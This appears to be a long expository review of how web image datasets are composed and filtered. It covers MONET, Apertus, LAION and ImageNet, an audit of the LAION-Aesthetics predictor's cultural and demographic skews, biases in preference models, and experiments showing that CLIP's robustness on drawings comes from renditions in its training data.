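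Aubin and colleagues call MONET's mix consistent with that of closed datasets such as Qwen-Image's, which is fair for most subjects, but Qwen-Image's design share is three times MONET's. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in content, because MONET's duplicate filter largely ignores text and can treat two charts made from the same template as copies. It gave two bar charts with entirely different data a similarity of 0.92, above the 0.75 threshold for duplicates. A pipeline with such a filter will lose charts, quotation cards and slides. The rest may come from different definitions of design or a different labelling program, and the published shares alone are not enough to separate these causes.

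### Medium in MONET

Aubin and colleagues sorted 1.5 million randomly chosen images by medium using Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. They had first tried CLIP but dropped it because it tended to confuse what a picture shows with how it was made. Of the 15 styles they used, eight are kinds of photography, four are kinds of art, and the other three are 3D renders, graphic design and "other". The largest was casual photography, a catch-all for everyday colour photographs such as snapshots, selfies, and pictures of travel and food.

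The instructions leave some cases unclear. Aubin and colleagues say that a photograph of a painting and the painting itself should get different labels, but their definition of traditional art includes photographic reproductions of paintings. The instructions also have no separate style for AI-generated images. The model had to label images by visible signs such as grain and lens blur, so it may have labelled a convincing AI-generated snapshot as photography.

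### An even split between photographs and graphics

The image counts for Apertus 1.5 are much more balanced. ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released this open multimodal model in October 2026. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) defined 61 image types, 26 for graphics and 35 for photographs, and used CLIP to assign about 1% of the images in six of their source datasets to these types.

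Most of the six datasets were split roughly evenly between graphics and photographs. The exception was a set of images from scientific papers on arXiv, which was overwhelmingly graphics. One of the evenly split datasets, DataComp-1B, is a filtered version of CommonPool, which also supplied over a third of PixelProse. Its even split is hard to reconcile with the 86% photographs in PixelProse unless much of the gap comes from differences in how the categories were defined.

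Gemini and CLIP probably distinguish photographs from graphics differently. The most common graphics in the Apertus sources include brand logos, book and magazine covers, scientific plots and images with quotations laid over them. Gemini might well label a picture of a book cover as a photograph, while CLIP, choosing from the 61 types, would label it as a graphic. Xu and colleagues checked their labels by looking at examples that CLIP had classified with high confidence. Most looked right, but this check leaves out the doubtful cases and gives no error rate.

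A dataset that is half graphics could still contain little artwork, and hardly any watercolours, if most of the graphics are logos and diagrams. Xu and colleagues found relatively few data tables, maps and flowcharts among graphics.

Developers can change the mix by adding a source. Art Museums PD-440K, a museum collection, supplied about 3% of the image tokens (the units into which Apertus divides pictures) available for the second stage of training. It supplied about a third of those available for the third stage, where the total was much smaller, so a single figure for the whole training set would hide the difference between stages.

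### Do scenery, food and animals dominate?

Objects and people make up 48% of MONET's labels by CLIP's count, while nature and food make up 27%, or 43% if urban scenes are included. The common description of everyday photographs as scenery, food and animals therefore does not fit MONET well. In Qwen-Image's data, design is the largest group and objects come second.

Among the photographs in the Apertus sources, objects are again the largest group and people the second, and the remaining five groups each make up about 5% to 10%. Xu and colleagues count food as an object, and it is one of the most prominent types in that group, along with clothing, vehicles, electronic devices and home goods. Insects, astronomy and historic sites are rare.

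ImageNet has 1,000 categories, of which 398 are animals, including more than 100 breeds of dog. The categories are similar in size, so animals also account for around 40% of the images. Only about ten categories are landscapes, such as "cliff" and "seashore", and most of the rest are manufactured objects. Three categories are kinds of people (baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver). People appear in many of the other photographs, but the labels do not record them.

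The best evidence on Flickr comes from *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024), which compared YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr images, with CC12M and DataComp-1B. Zeng, Yin and Liu used one model to caption images from all three datasets, then looked for recurring topics in the captions. Three of the five topics for YFCC100M consisted of outdoor words. A summary by GPT-4o listed group activities, city life and peaceful natural settings as the collection's main features. Scenery and people are therefore both prominent on Flickr, while food and animals are less so.

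By contrast, DataComp-1B leaned towards digital graphics and single products on plain backgrounds, with few people, and CC12M combined rooms, dining tables and social events with some graphics. Zeng and colleagues attribute DataComp-1B's pattern partly to filtering that selected images resembling ImageNet's, which tend to show one central object. They trace Flickr's emphasis on outdoor scenes and people to what its users choose to upload.

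### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Researchers can also compare datasets without choosing categories in advance, by training a classifier to guess which dataset an image came from and measuring how often it is right. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced this test in 2011 and called it "Name That Dataset". They reasoned that if datasets were fair samples of the visual world, nobody should be able to tell them apart.

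*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), by Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He, repeated the test with modern networks on YFCC100M, CC12M and DataComp-1B. The classifier identified which dataset an image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty human experts averaged 45.4%. Liu and He concluded that the form of the bias remained largely unclear.

Zeng and colleagues tried to identify what distinguishes the datasets by removing information from the images. They trained a new classifier on each altered version, using a million images from each dataset. Their classifier reached 82.0% accuracy on the original images, with a shorter training run than Liu and He's.

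| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies, in greyscale) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of distances from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of object types, pixel by pixel | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| List of the objects present | about 52% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |

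The three rows before the last give the most information about subject. A list of objects contains no colour, texture or layout, yet it is enough to identify the right dataset about half the time. Captions are harder to interpret because they can mention medium as well as subject. For example, "logo" and "design" were typical words for CC12M and DataComp-1B. Outlines are also ambiguous, because they could differ either because the datasets show different things or because one has more flat graphics with clean edges. Even average colour helps identify the dataset, mainly because YFCC100M's images are darker.

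Zeng and colleagues concluded that subject and shape contribute heavily to the differences. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the accuracy comes from image size instead. Images in DataComp-1B, for example, are often small, and resizing every image to one standard size leaves traces that a network can learn.

Saleknia and Sabokrou generated textures with no recognisable content and gave them to three classifiers trained on real images to identify which dataset an image came from. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, the classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp-1B. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC12M, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC12M. In another experiment, the researchers shrank every image to half the standard width and height, then enlarged it again. Accuracy fell from between 84% and 87% to between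 68% and 72%. Some of that loss may be due to missing detail, and the classifiers still did far better than chance.

A further test measured differences in content without training on the dataset names. DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels, converted each image into a vector. Sorting the vectors into three clusters and choosing the most accurate match between clusters and datasets gave 46.95% accuracy. The same procedure recovered the categories of CIFAR-10's tiny images with 81.8% accuracy. Larger versions of DINOv2 did better on CIFAR-10 but not on the three web datasets.

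Saleknia and Sabokrou take this as evidence that the datasets differ little in content, but clustering can miss real differences. It groups images by their largest differences, perhaps separating people from products, and every dataset may contain some of each. A simple classifier they trained on the same DINOv2 vectors, labelled by dataset, reached 66.9% accuracy. If those vectors carry little trace of image size, as they argue, most of that accuracy must come from content. Size is clearly a strong clue, but it cannot easily explain why a bare list of objects identifies an image's dataset as well as it does.

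Neither result says much about rare media, because guessing accuracy responds weakly to them. With two datasets of equal size, the best possible accuracy from knowing only an image's category is

accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two datasets' category shares. Suppose a classifier knows only whether an image is a rendition. By the default estimates, the shares are 13.86% for LAION and 1.18% for ImageNet, so d is 0.127 and the best possible accuracy is 56%. A twelvefold difference in renditions is worth only six points more than tossing a coin. Two datasets that both lack drawings would show no difference at all on this measure, even if both were badly skewed.

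### From composition to harm

Counting the images in a dataset doesn't show how a model trained on it will perform. A small share of a large dataset can also be a large number of images. Even by the strict count, 7.9% of LAION is renditions, which amounts to almost 16 million images, about 12 times as many as in ImageNet's whole training set.

Aubin and colleagues trained an image generator on MONET alone and tested it on DPG, a benchmark of long prompts. It scored 85.6 overall but 79.6 in a category that includes writing text inside an image. They attribute the lower score to MONET having few images paired with descriptions of the text in them. This is plausible, but they did not train a second model with more such images. Their system also compresses each image by a factor of 32 before learning from it, which could blur small letters whatever the dataset contains. To isolate the effect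 of medium, researchers need to train otherwise identical models on different mixes of pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues built their classifiers for this purpose.

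## An audit of an aesthetic filter, and who is left out

MONET includes an image from LAION or COYO only if an aesthetic predictor gave it a score of at least 5. A filter like this changes the mix of pictures in a dataset. The non-profit behind the LAION datasets released a widely used predictor, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, in 2022. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited it on about 1.2 billion web images and 330,000 images of art, and found that it gives its highest scores to realistic landscapes, street scenes and portraits, mostly by western or Japanese artists.

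### How the predictor scores an image

The predictor estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. CLIP first turns the image into a vector of 768 numbers, and the predictor combines those numbers into a score. The copy in a toolbox of image-quality measures, IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, has five layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Neural networks normally put a non-linear step between such layers, but here those steps are switched off. Weighted sums of weighted sums are still weighted sums, so the five layers amount to one formula:

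score = w · z + b

Here z is CLIP's vector for the image, rescaled to length 1; w is a fixed list of 768 weights; and b is a constant.

Soft focus might spoil a product photograph but suit a painting of a harbour at dawn, and a formula this simple can treat the two differently only if CLIP's vector already encodes the difference. It also takes no caption or prompt as input, so a picture that a user asked to look ugly gets the same score as an identical picture that came out ugly by accident.

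LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, writes in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022) that some more complex versions of the aesthetic filter predicted people's ratings slightly better. His team chose the simple one because they liked how it ranked LAION's images.

### Where the ratings came from

The predictor learned from three collections of rated images. Taylor and colleagues reconstructed the collections' history from blog posts, code, data files and an unlisted video in which Schuhmann explains how he built the model.

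| Collection | Images | What they are | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 (60%) | Photographs from an online contest site | The site's members | 201 |
| SAC | 146,372 (34%) | AI-generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 (6%) | Logos from the web | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

The contest site, dpchallenge.com, is in English. The AVA photographs and votes date from 2002 to 2012, when less than a third of the world's population used the internet. In SAC, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. Its documentation warns that most of them probably live in the United States and Europe and that their taste will lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

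The three collections also differ in what they measure. SAC and LAION-Logos record how much someone liked a picture, whereas AVA's scores come from contest members judging how good a photograph was for a set theme, such as skyscapes. In AVA, photographs entered under themes such as fear tended to score lower, so a model trained on the raw scores may learn to give lower scores to gloomy pictures. Photographs that divided the voters were often unconventional, but the predictor learned only from average scores, which hide such disagreement. A photograph that every voter gives a 5 has the same average as one that half the voters give a 1 and half a 9.

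Schuhmann says in the video that he included each collection once because that suited his "subjective taste". He encouraged others to try larger rating collections and newer versions of CLIP, and asked for volunteers to continue the work. LAION had not released a replacement by January 2026.

This history may explain the pattern in the predictor's scores, but it isn't enough to determine which ratings were responsible. Someone could test that by retraining the model without AVA, or with ratings from people in other countries, and scoring the same art again.

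### Selecting and grading

Developers use the predictor to select training images. Schuhmann's team scored the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B that have English captions and published subsets at several cut-offs:

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the English-captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

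The developers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the subset scoring 5 or more. MONET's cut-off of 5.0 was based on the same predictor, since Aubin and colleagues cite the code repository that Taylor and colleagues audited. Aubin and colleagues also used the aesthetic score, along with resolution, to decide which copy of a near-duplicate image to keep.

Researchers also use the predictor to grade the output of image generators, for example by reporting the share of generated images that score above 6.5. Using the same predictor to filter training data and grade output is circular, because a generator trained only on high-scoring pictures will tend to produce high-scoring pictures, whether or not people would call them better.

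### Scores for museum art

Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. They focused on images that scored 6.5 or higher because researchers often treat that score as a sign of high quality. Only 177 images reached it. These were 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, two drawings, a tempera painting and a piece of stained glass. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of the 177.

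| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas, and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
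| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

European paintings score higher than the museum's photographs, so the predictor does not simply give higher scores to pictures taken with a camera. But many of those photographs are old and monochrome, so the comparison does not show how paintings would score against modern colour photographs.

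The second art collection, WikiArt, contains 81,444 images, mainly by Western artists of the mid-1800s to mid-1900s. It labels style and subject separately. By style, the median score is 5.87 for Realism, 5.50 for Cubism, 5.05 for Pop Art and 4.96 for Abstract Expressionism. By subject, it is 5.97 for cityscapes, 5.90 for portraits, 5.87 for landscapes and 4.94 for abstract paintings.

The predictor seems to score recognisable, conventional scenes higher, regardless of how smoothly the artist painted them. This differs slightly from Taylor and colleagues' suggestion that it could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism. In their figures, Impressionism, with its visible brushwork, has a median of 5.89, a little above Realism. Salvador Dalí painted melting clocks with great precision, yet his median is 5.17, below Picasso's 5.51.

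Two painters of French street scenes, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, have the highest scores. Of their 384 works in WikiArt, 376 scored 6.5 or higher. Only 539 cityscapes in the whole collection scored that high, so these two artists may account for most of them.

### Flat pictures and photographed objects

Taylor and colleagues point out that the museum results may partly reflect a preference for flat, figurative pictures. A painting fills the whole image, whereas a bowl or a helmet is photographed as an object, often against a plain background. If the predictor gives such photographs low scores, any department full of objects will score poorly, wherever the objects came from.

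The table supports this explanation, since a simple preference for western culture would not produce these scores. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median score as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania (4.72 and 4.71). Greek and Roman art, which western critics have admired for centuries, has the lowest median of any department, and none of its 30,011 images reached 6.5.

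A fairer test would compare similar kinds of work, such as Persian and Mughal manuscript paintings with European paintings. The museum's records list the culture and materials of each work, so this comparison should be possible, but Taylor and colleagues do not report one. They do find that Japanese prints, which are also non-western flat art, score very well. They attribute this to a long western fascination with Japanese art, though the prints' landscape subjects would also explain it.

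Even if the confound explains the whole gap, the filter would still have unequal effects, because removing photographs of carved and woven objects excludes the most work from traditions whose major works are masks, textiles and vessels. This harm can occur even if the ratings reflect no hostility to those cultures.

### What a cut-off of 5.0 removes

The medians show roughly what a filter like MONET's would do to WikiArt. Half of its 4,968 abstract paintings score 4.94 or less, so a cut-off of 5.0 would remove at least 2,484 of them. It would keep at least half of the 10,733 Realist works, and probably many more, because their median is well above 5.0. A cut-off of 6 would remove every abstract painting but keep 4,155 Realist works (39%). At the museum, 15 of the 19 departments have medians below 5.0, so a cut-off of 5.0 would remove at least half of the works in each of those 15.

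The filter could still increase abstract painting's share of a web dataset, while making it scarcer relative to landscapes and portraits. The same cut-off removes three-quarters of LAION-5B's English-captioned images. The median abstract painting is only 0.06 short of the cut-off, so perhaps 40% to 50% of abstract paintings would pass, compared with 25% of web images.

About half of the web images score below 4.5, so the typical Egyptian or Islamic work scores slightly higher than the typical web image. Museum photographs are usually well lit and carefully framed, which may help. But none of the 32,514 images from the African, ancient American and Oceanian, Egyptian and Islamic departments reached 6.5. About nine would have if they passed as often as web images do, and about 23 would have at the museum's overall rate.

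### Captions that mention women, men and LGBTQ+ people

For the web images, Taylor and colleagues compared captions, using a statistic called pointwise mutual information (PMI). It measures how much more or less often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI = log [ P(word and kept) / (P(word) × P(kept)) ]

P(word) is the share of all captions that contain the word, P(kept) is the share of images that pass the filter, and P(word and kept) is the share for which both are true. Suppose a filter keeps 1,000 images out of a million, and a word appears in 1% of all captions. By chance, about 10 of the kept images would have the word in their captions. If 20 do, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If only five do, the PMI is −0.69. A PMI of zero means the filter and the word are unrelated.

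Of the identity terms tested, those for women had the highest PMI, meaning that images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to reach a score of 6.5. Images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than average to reach it. Images were also more likely to be included when their captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians, and less likely when they mentioned Jews or Muslims.

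PMI does not measure how many images are involved. The terms for white and Latino people both had a PMI of −0.95, but above the 6.5 cut-off, 9,617 images have captions that mention white people and only 26 have captions that mention Latino people. "Woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 captions above the cut-off, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in nine and "non-binary" in none. The PMI values for the rarest terms are unreliable because they are based on so few images, but the terms are clearly scarce.

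A caption can also mention a group that the image does not show, as in an advertisement for women's shoes, or leave out one that it does show. Taylor and colleagues note that captions rarely say that someone is white, which may explain why terms for African and Asian people had higher PMIs than terms for Europeans.

The comparison starts from images that had already scored at least 4.5, so it leaves out the predictor's effect on the other half of the web images. It also does not control for the type of picture. If captions mention women more often on portraits and men more often on product pictures, a preference for portraits could produce much of the gap.

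### Other audits of scoring models

Mingyang Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested the predictor without captions by altering one property of a photograph at a time. In 210 photographs of real faces, Xu lightened or darkened the skin in small steps. The scores fell in both directions, and the unaltered photograph scored near the top. Changing the background by the same amount lowered the scores about as much, so the penalty was not specific to skin. Blurring the whole image lowered them about six times as much.

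On AI-generated faces, the same method had suggested a strong preference for darker skin. On real faces, it showed a very small preference for lighter skin instead. Audits that use only synthetic faces can therefore mislead. Xu considers the results compatible with the idea that the predictor measures photorealism, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the predictor gives lower scores to damaged images. The test used faces and bodies, not art, and Xu does not claim that it bears on the findings about captions or cultures.

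Other scoring models, called preference models, learn from people's choices between generated images, and developers use them to tune generators. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited 40 facial attributes one by one and checked which edits went with higher scores. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with scores in four of the five preference models. They included LAION's predictor as a control and saw no clear pattern in its scores. Its strongest correlations were positive for blond hair and earrings and negative for a moustache, which would fit the finding on captions about women, but all were modest (below 0.4).

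*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a generator adjusts its images to raise their scores. In one experiment, the prompts named an occupation but no race or gender, and the starting images showed people of various races. Optimising for HPS, a preference model, changed 89.2% of the images of non-White people so much that a classifier then labelled them White. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward, another preference model, and 36.2% for CLIP. Optimising for LAION's aesthetic score had a different effect, increasing sexual content more for women than for men with one of the three generators.

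These results concern people rather than media, and most concern other scorers. Unlike Taylor and colleagues' audit, however, they measure changes in finished images.

Aubin and colleagues used a vision-language model to check who and what appears in about 5 million of MONET's images. European and North American settings dominated, and both the lightest and the darkest skin tones were under-represented. They blame the web sources for most of this. They did not repeat the check on the images they filtered out, so the effect of the aesthetic cut-off is unknown.

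### What generators produce

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether generators would make unconventional pictures on request. They took 300 captions from COCO and had a vision-language model rewrite each one to ask for two to four qualities that people usually consider bad, such as poor lighting. Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption, and the same vision-language model judged which picture fitted the rewritten caption better.

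Guo and colleagues compared three aesthetically tuned image generators with their untuned versions. Two of the tuned generators followed unconventional requests significantly less often, while the third showed no significant drop. For DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator tuned for aesthetic scores, the picture made for the unconventional request fitted that request no better than the ordinary picture did in about 64% of cases. Google's Nano Banana handled both ordinary and unconventional requests well, so a generator can make attractive pictures by default without losing the ability to make others.

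Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 real paintings with HPSv3, a later version of HPS. The paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth out of 12 on a leaderboard made up mostly of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, whereas typical AI-generated images in a polished style score between 10 and 15. A model that matches images to text easily connected the paintings with their descriptions, so their content was not obscure.

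HPSv3 also gave lower scores to unconventional photographs. Guo and colleagues selected 2,928 deliberately blurred, grainy or otherwise unconventional photographs from AVA and compared each with a clean generated image of the same content. The clean image scored 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt asked for the unconventional style. The bias therefore favours polished images, even over photographs.

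None of these experiments tested LAION's predictor. The untuned generators handled the same requests fairly well, which suggests that the main cause is tuning rather than the selection of training images.

There is also direct evidence that a generator can fall back on stock motifs. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) found that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, can produce nearly the same picture for unrelated prompts when it does not recognise the words. For example, it may respond to "pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, with a painting of a woman whose face is hidden by a cloud. They identified ten of these default images by hand, then found more by analysing over 750,000 images made from users' prompts.

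Most users rarely see these fallback images, because a single familiar word in the prompt usually makes the picture more recognisable. People who write in less common languages, or about things missing from the training data, are more likely to see them. The fallback in this example is a surreal painting, so the study does not show that generators default to realism. Midjourney does not disclose its training data, so nobody outside the company can say whether an aesthetic filter contributed.

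### Measured harm and inferred harm

The argument that the predictor harms under-represented cultures has four steps. The predictor gives some kinds of art lower scores, so a developer who applies a cut-off keeps fewer of those images. A generator trained on what remains learns less about them, and people who want such images get worse results. Taylor and colleagues measured the lower scores directly, and the loss of images can be calculated for any collection whose scores are known.

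The later steps are inferences. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which generators struggled with Native American and Persian art, and suggest that wide use of the predictor may make this worse. That is plausible, but those generators could have struggled simply because the web has few well-captioned examples of such art. The audit also did not test how models describe pictures, so it cannot show that they describe non-western art less accurately.

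One experiment comes close to testing the link between filtering and output. Aubin and colleagues trained two identical generators, one on MONET and one on the same number of images drawn at random from the unfiltered sources. The generator trained on MONET did better on prompt following, image-text agreement and an aesthetic score. Any proposal to drop such filters has to address this benefit. But MONET also differs from its sources in safety filtering, duplicates and captions, so the aesthetic cut-off may explain only a little of the improvement. Aubin and colleagues did not report results by culture or artistic style, which would have shown whether the output got worse for any of them.

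### Fairness and consent

The fairness argument does not depend on all of these steps. A single score presented as "aesthetics" makes a small group's taste the standard for everyone, and developers who rely on it may never learn which traditions they have discarded. On this view, ranking a Cortès street scene above nearly everything by Picasso and calling the result quality is unfair regardless of how it affects the generators.

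Adding more of the neglected art to training sets could correct this, but it raises the problem of consent. LAION-5B contains millions of copyrighted images, and both LAION and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, have faced lawsuits. The images that score 6.5 or more come disproportionately from sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. A high score meant that these people's pictures helped to build systems that may compete with them for work. The predictor's training data has the same problem, since neither the photographers nor the voters on dpchallenge.com agreed to its use.

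Taylor and colleagues caution that greater inclusion could worsen the harms of image generators. The filter most clearly favours women, who are also the main targets of apps that generate fake nude images. More pictures of women in training data could make fake nudes easier to produce, though the audit did not test this.

The copyright objection is weaker for much of the art that scored lowest, because the museum images are all in the public domain. A developer could add thousands of Egyptian and Islamic works without taking anything from a living artist. But a community may object to the use of its sacred objects, however old they are, even when that use is legal. The museum's categories also have a colonial history. Taylor and colleagues point out that a single department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania is a relic of the idea of "primitive art".

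They want developers to use measures that describe a picture, such as how photorealistic it is, and to state which qualities they are selecting for, rather than look for a better universal score. AVA's makers set a precedent by grouping some of its photographs into 14 styles, including motion blur and long exposure. The proposal largely avoids the consent problem for grading generated images, because a developer can stop marking down abstract pictures without collecting more of them. The conflict remains for choosing training data, because an artist may want the style to count as good art but still not want to supply the examples.

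## Training a model without drawings and paintings

CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than models trained on ImageNet do. For several years, researchers mostly took this as a sign that CLIP could generalise to styles it had not seen. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by training CLIP models on natural images alone. These models were about as accurate on photographs as models trained on an ordinary sample of LAION, but less than half as accurate on most sets of renditions.

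### Why CLIP seemed to generalise

*VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports that ViT-L/14, one of OpenAI's larger CLIP models, scores 75.5% on ImageNet, 59.6% on ImageNet-Sketch and 87.8% on ImageNet-R. The ImageNet-R score is high partly because the model chooses among only 200 categories. Earlier networks did much worse on unfamiliar pictures. Radford and colleagues discuss seven test sets that differ from ImageNet in style or source, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet, makes five times as many mistakes on these seven sets as on ImageNet itself.

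A better model tends to do better on every test, so a high score on sketches doesn't by itself show that a model copes well with a change of style. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) proposed a measure that allows for this, called effective robustness. Among models trained on ImageNet, accuracy on a shifted test such as ImageNet-Sketch rises predictably with accuracy on ImageNet:

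logit(predicted accuracy) = α + β · logit(ImageNet accuracy)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and α and β come from fitting a line to the scores of many models. Effective robustness is a model's actual accuracy on the shifted test minus its predicted accuracy, so a model exactly on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. Suppose α is −1.5 and β is 1. A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet has a logit of 1.10, so its predicted logit on sketches is −0.40, or 40% accuracy. If it actually scores 60%, its effective robustness is 20 percentage points.

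Radford and colleagues found that every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models, closing up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted tests. They mentioned CLIP's large and diverse training data as only one possible cause. In hindsight, their result on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, looks like a clue. CLIP got only 88%, which is worse than a very simple classifier that works directly from the pixels, and they found almost no images resembling those digits in its training data.

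Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, compared five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its mix of images, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the contrastive loss (which rewards matching pairs). The mix of images was the main cause, and the other four contributed little or nothing. Fang and colleagues also made ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions have no effective robustness and typically lose more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted tests, so CLIP's training method does not produce the robustness without CLIP's data.

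### Duplicates and domain contamination

A diverse training set could help a model with drawings in two ways. Photographs of dogs in many poses and kinds of light might teach it a more general idea of a dog, one that also fits a cartoon. Or the training set might already contain many cartoon dogs. Fang and colleagues did not say which feature of the data mattered.

Researchers had already checked whether CLIP's training data contained the test images. Radford and colleagues searched it for near-copies of images from 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed a test score by more than 0.1%. Five of the researchers who later worked on the natural-image experiment tested the effect of similar images in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed every training image that resembled the test images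 more closely than ImageNet's own images do, and the retrained models lost little accuracy. The paper concluded that close similarity to the test sets could not alone explain CLIP's performance.

Removing near-copies still leaves other images in the same style. A charcoal drawing of a horse teaches a model what charcoal looks like, even if the test image is a charcoal drawing of a teapot. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call it domain contamination when training data contain images in the same style as a test that is supposed to be out-of-domain. Using their image classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the 187 million images in the reduced training set from 2023, or about 12 million, were renditions. By their default estimate, the 2023 study had removed only about a fifth of the renditions in LAION. Its models could have done well on sketches because they had been trained on millions of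 other sketches.

### Two filtered training sets

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the strict versions of their classifiers, which they had trained on hand-labelled images, to remove a whole style. Images that passed as natural became LAION-Natural (about 57 million images), and those that passed as renditions became LAION-Rendition (about 16 million). They left out the rest, nearly two-thirds of the collection.

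They also made mixed sets by replacing some images in LAION-Natural with renditions. LAION-Mix-16M, for example, has 16 million renditions and about 41 million natural images. Another set, LAION-Rand-57M, is a random sample of LAION. All of these sets are the same size as LAION-Natural, so a difference in accuracy cannot come from one model having more examples.

Every CLIP model in the experiment used the same design, ViT-B/32, a fairly small network that divides each image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers had to train each model from scratch, because a ready-made CLIP model would already have learned from drawings. They trained about 28 models, each for 32 passes through its data, using roughly 8,000 hours on A100 chips in total.

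The filter's precision for natural images was 98% on the validation set and 95% on the test set. At those rates, one to three million images in LAION-Natural would be misclassified. Many of them are probably borderline cases, but the "natural" model may still have seen some drawings. This would make the measured effect of removing renditions too small, so it does not weaken the main finding.

### Cleaning the tests

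The rendition test sets had a similar problem. They include some natural images, which make up about a tenth of DomainNet's "paintings", and these can inflate the score of a model trained without paintings. For example, a model that is right on 40% of natural images and 18% of renditions will score about 20% on a test that is one-tenth natural images.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore ran the same strict classifiers on the test sets and kept only the images that clearly belonged.

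| Test set | Original images | Images kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (validation images) | 50,000 | 17,864 | 36% |
| DomainNet, real | 175,327 | 60,148 | 34% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 15,847 | 53% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 34,564 | 68% |
| DomainNet, painting | 75,759 | 36,020 | 48% |
| DomainNet, infographics | 53,201 | 14,957 | 28% |
| DomainNet, quickdraw | 172,500 | 59,353 | 34% |

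The cleaning removed far more than the contamination. All 1,000 quickdraw doodles in the hand-labelled sample were renditions, yet the classifier discarded two-thirds of that test set because its confidence was too low. The cleaned tests therefore contain very typical photographs and very typical renditions. The cleaning is more likely to have removed paintings with a lot of fine texture, which a model trained on photographs might handle fairly well. This may exaggerate the gap between photographs and renditions, so the results on the original tests are a useful check.

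### Results

The researchers averaged accuracy over five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets. All four models in the table trained on 57 million images.

| Tests | LAION-Natural | LAION-Mix-13M | LAION-Mix-16M | LAION-Rand-57M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, cleaned | 39.72% | 38.97% | 38.58% | 36.99% |
| Renditions, cleaned | 17.81% | 40.78% | 42.07% | 39.58% |
| Natural, original | 36.88% | 37.28% | 36.92% | 37.62% |
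| Renditions, original | 21.98% | 40.48% | 41.46% | 40.66% |

Swapping in 16 million renditions raised the score on renditions by 24 percentage points on the cleaned tests and 19 on the original tests. The score on natural images fell by about one point on the cleaned tests and did not fall on the original tests.

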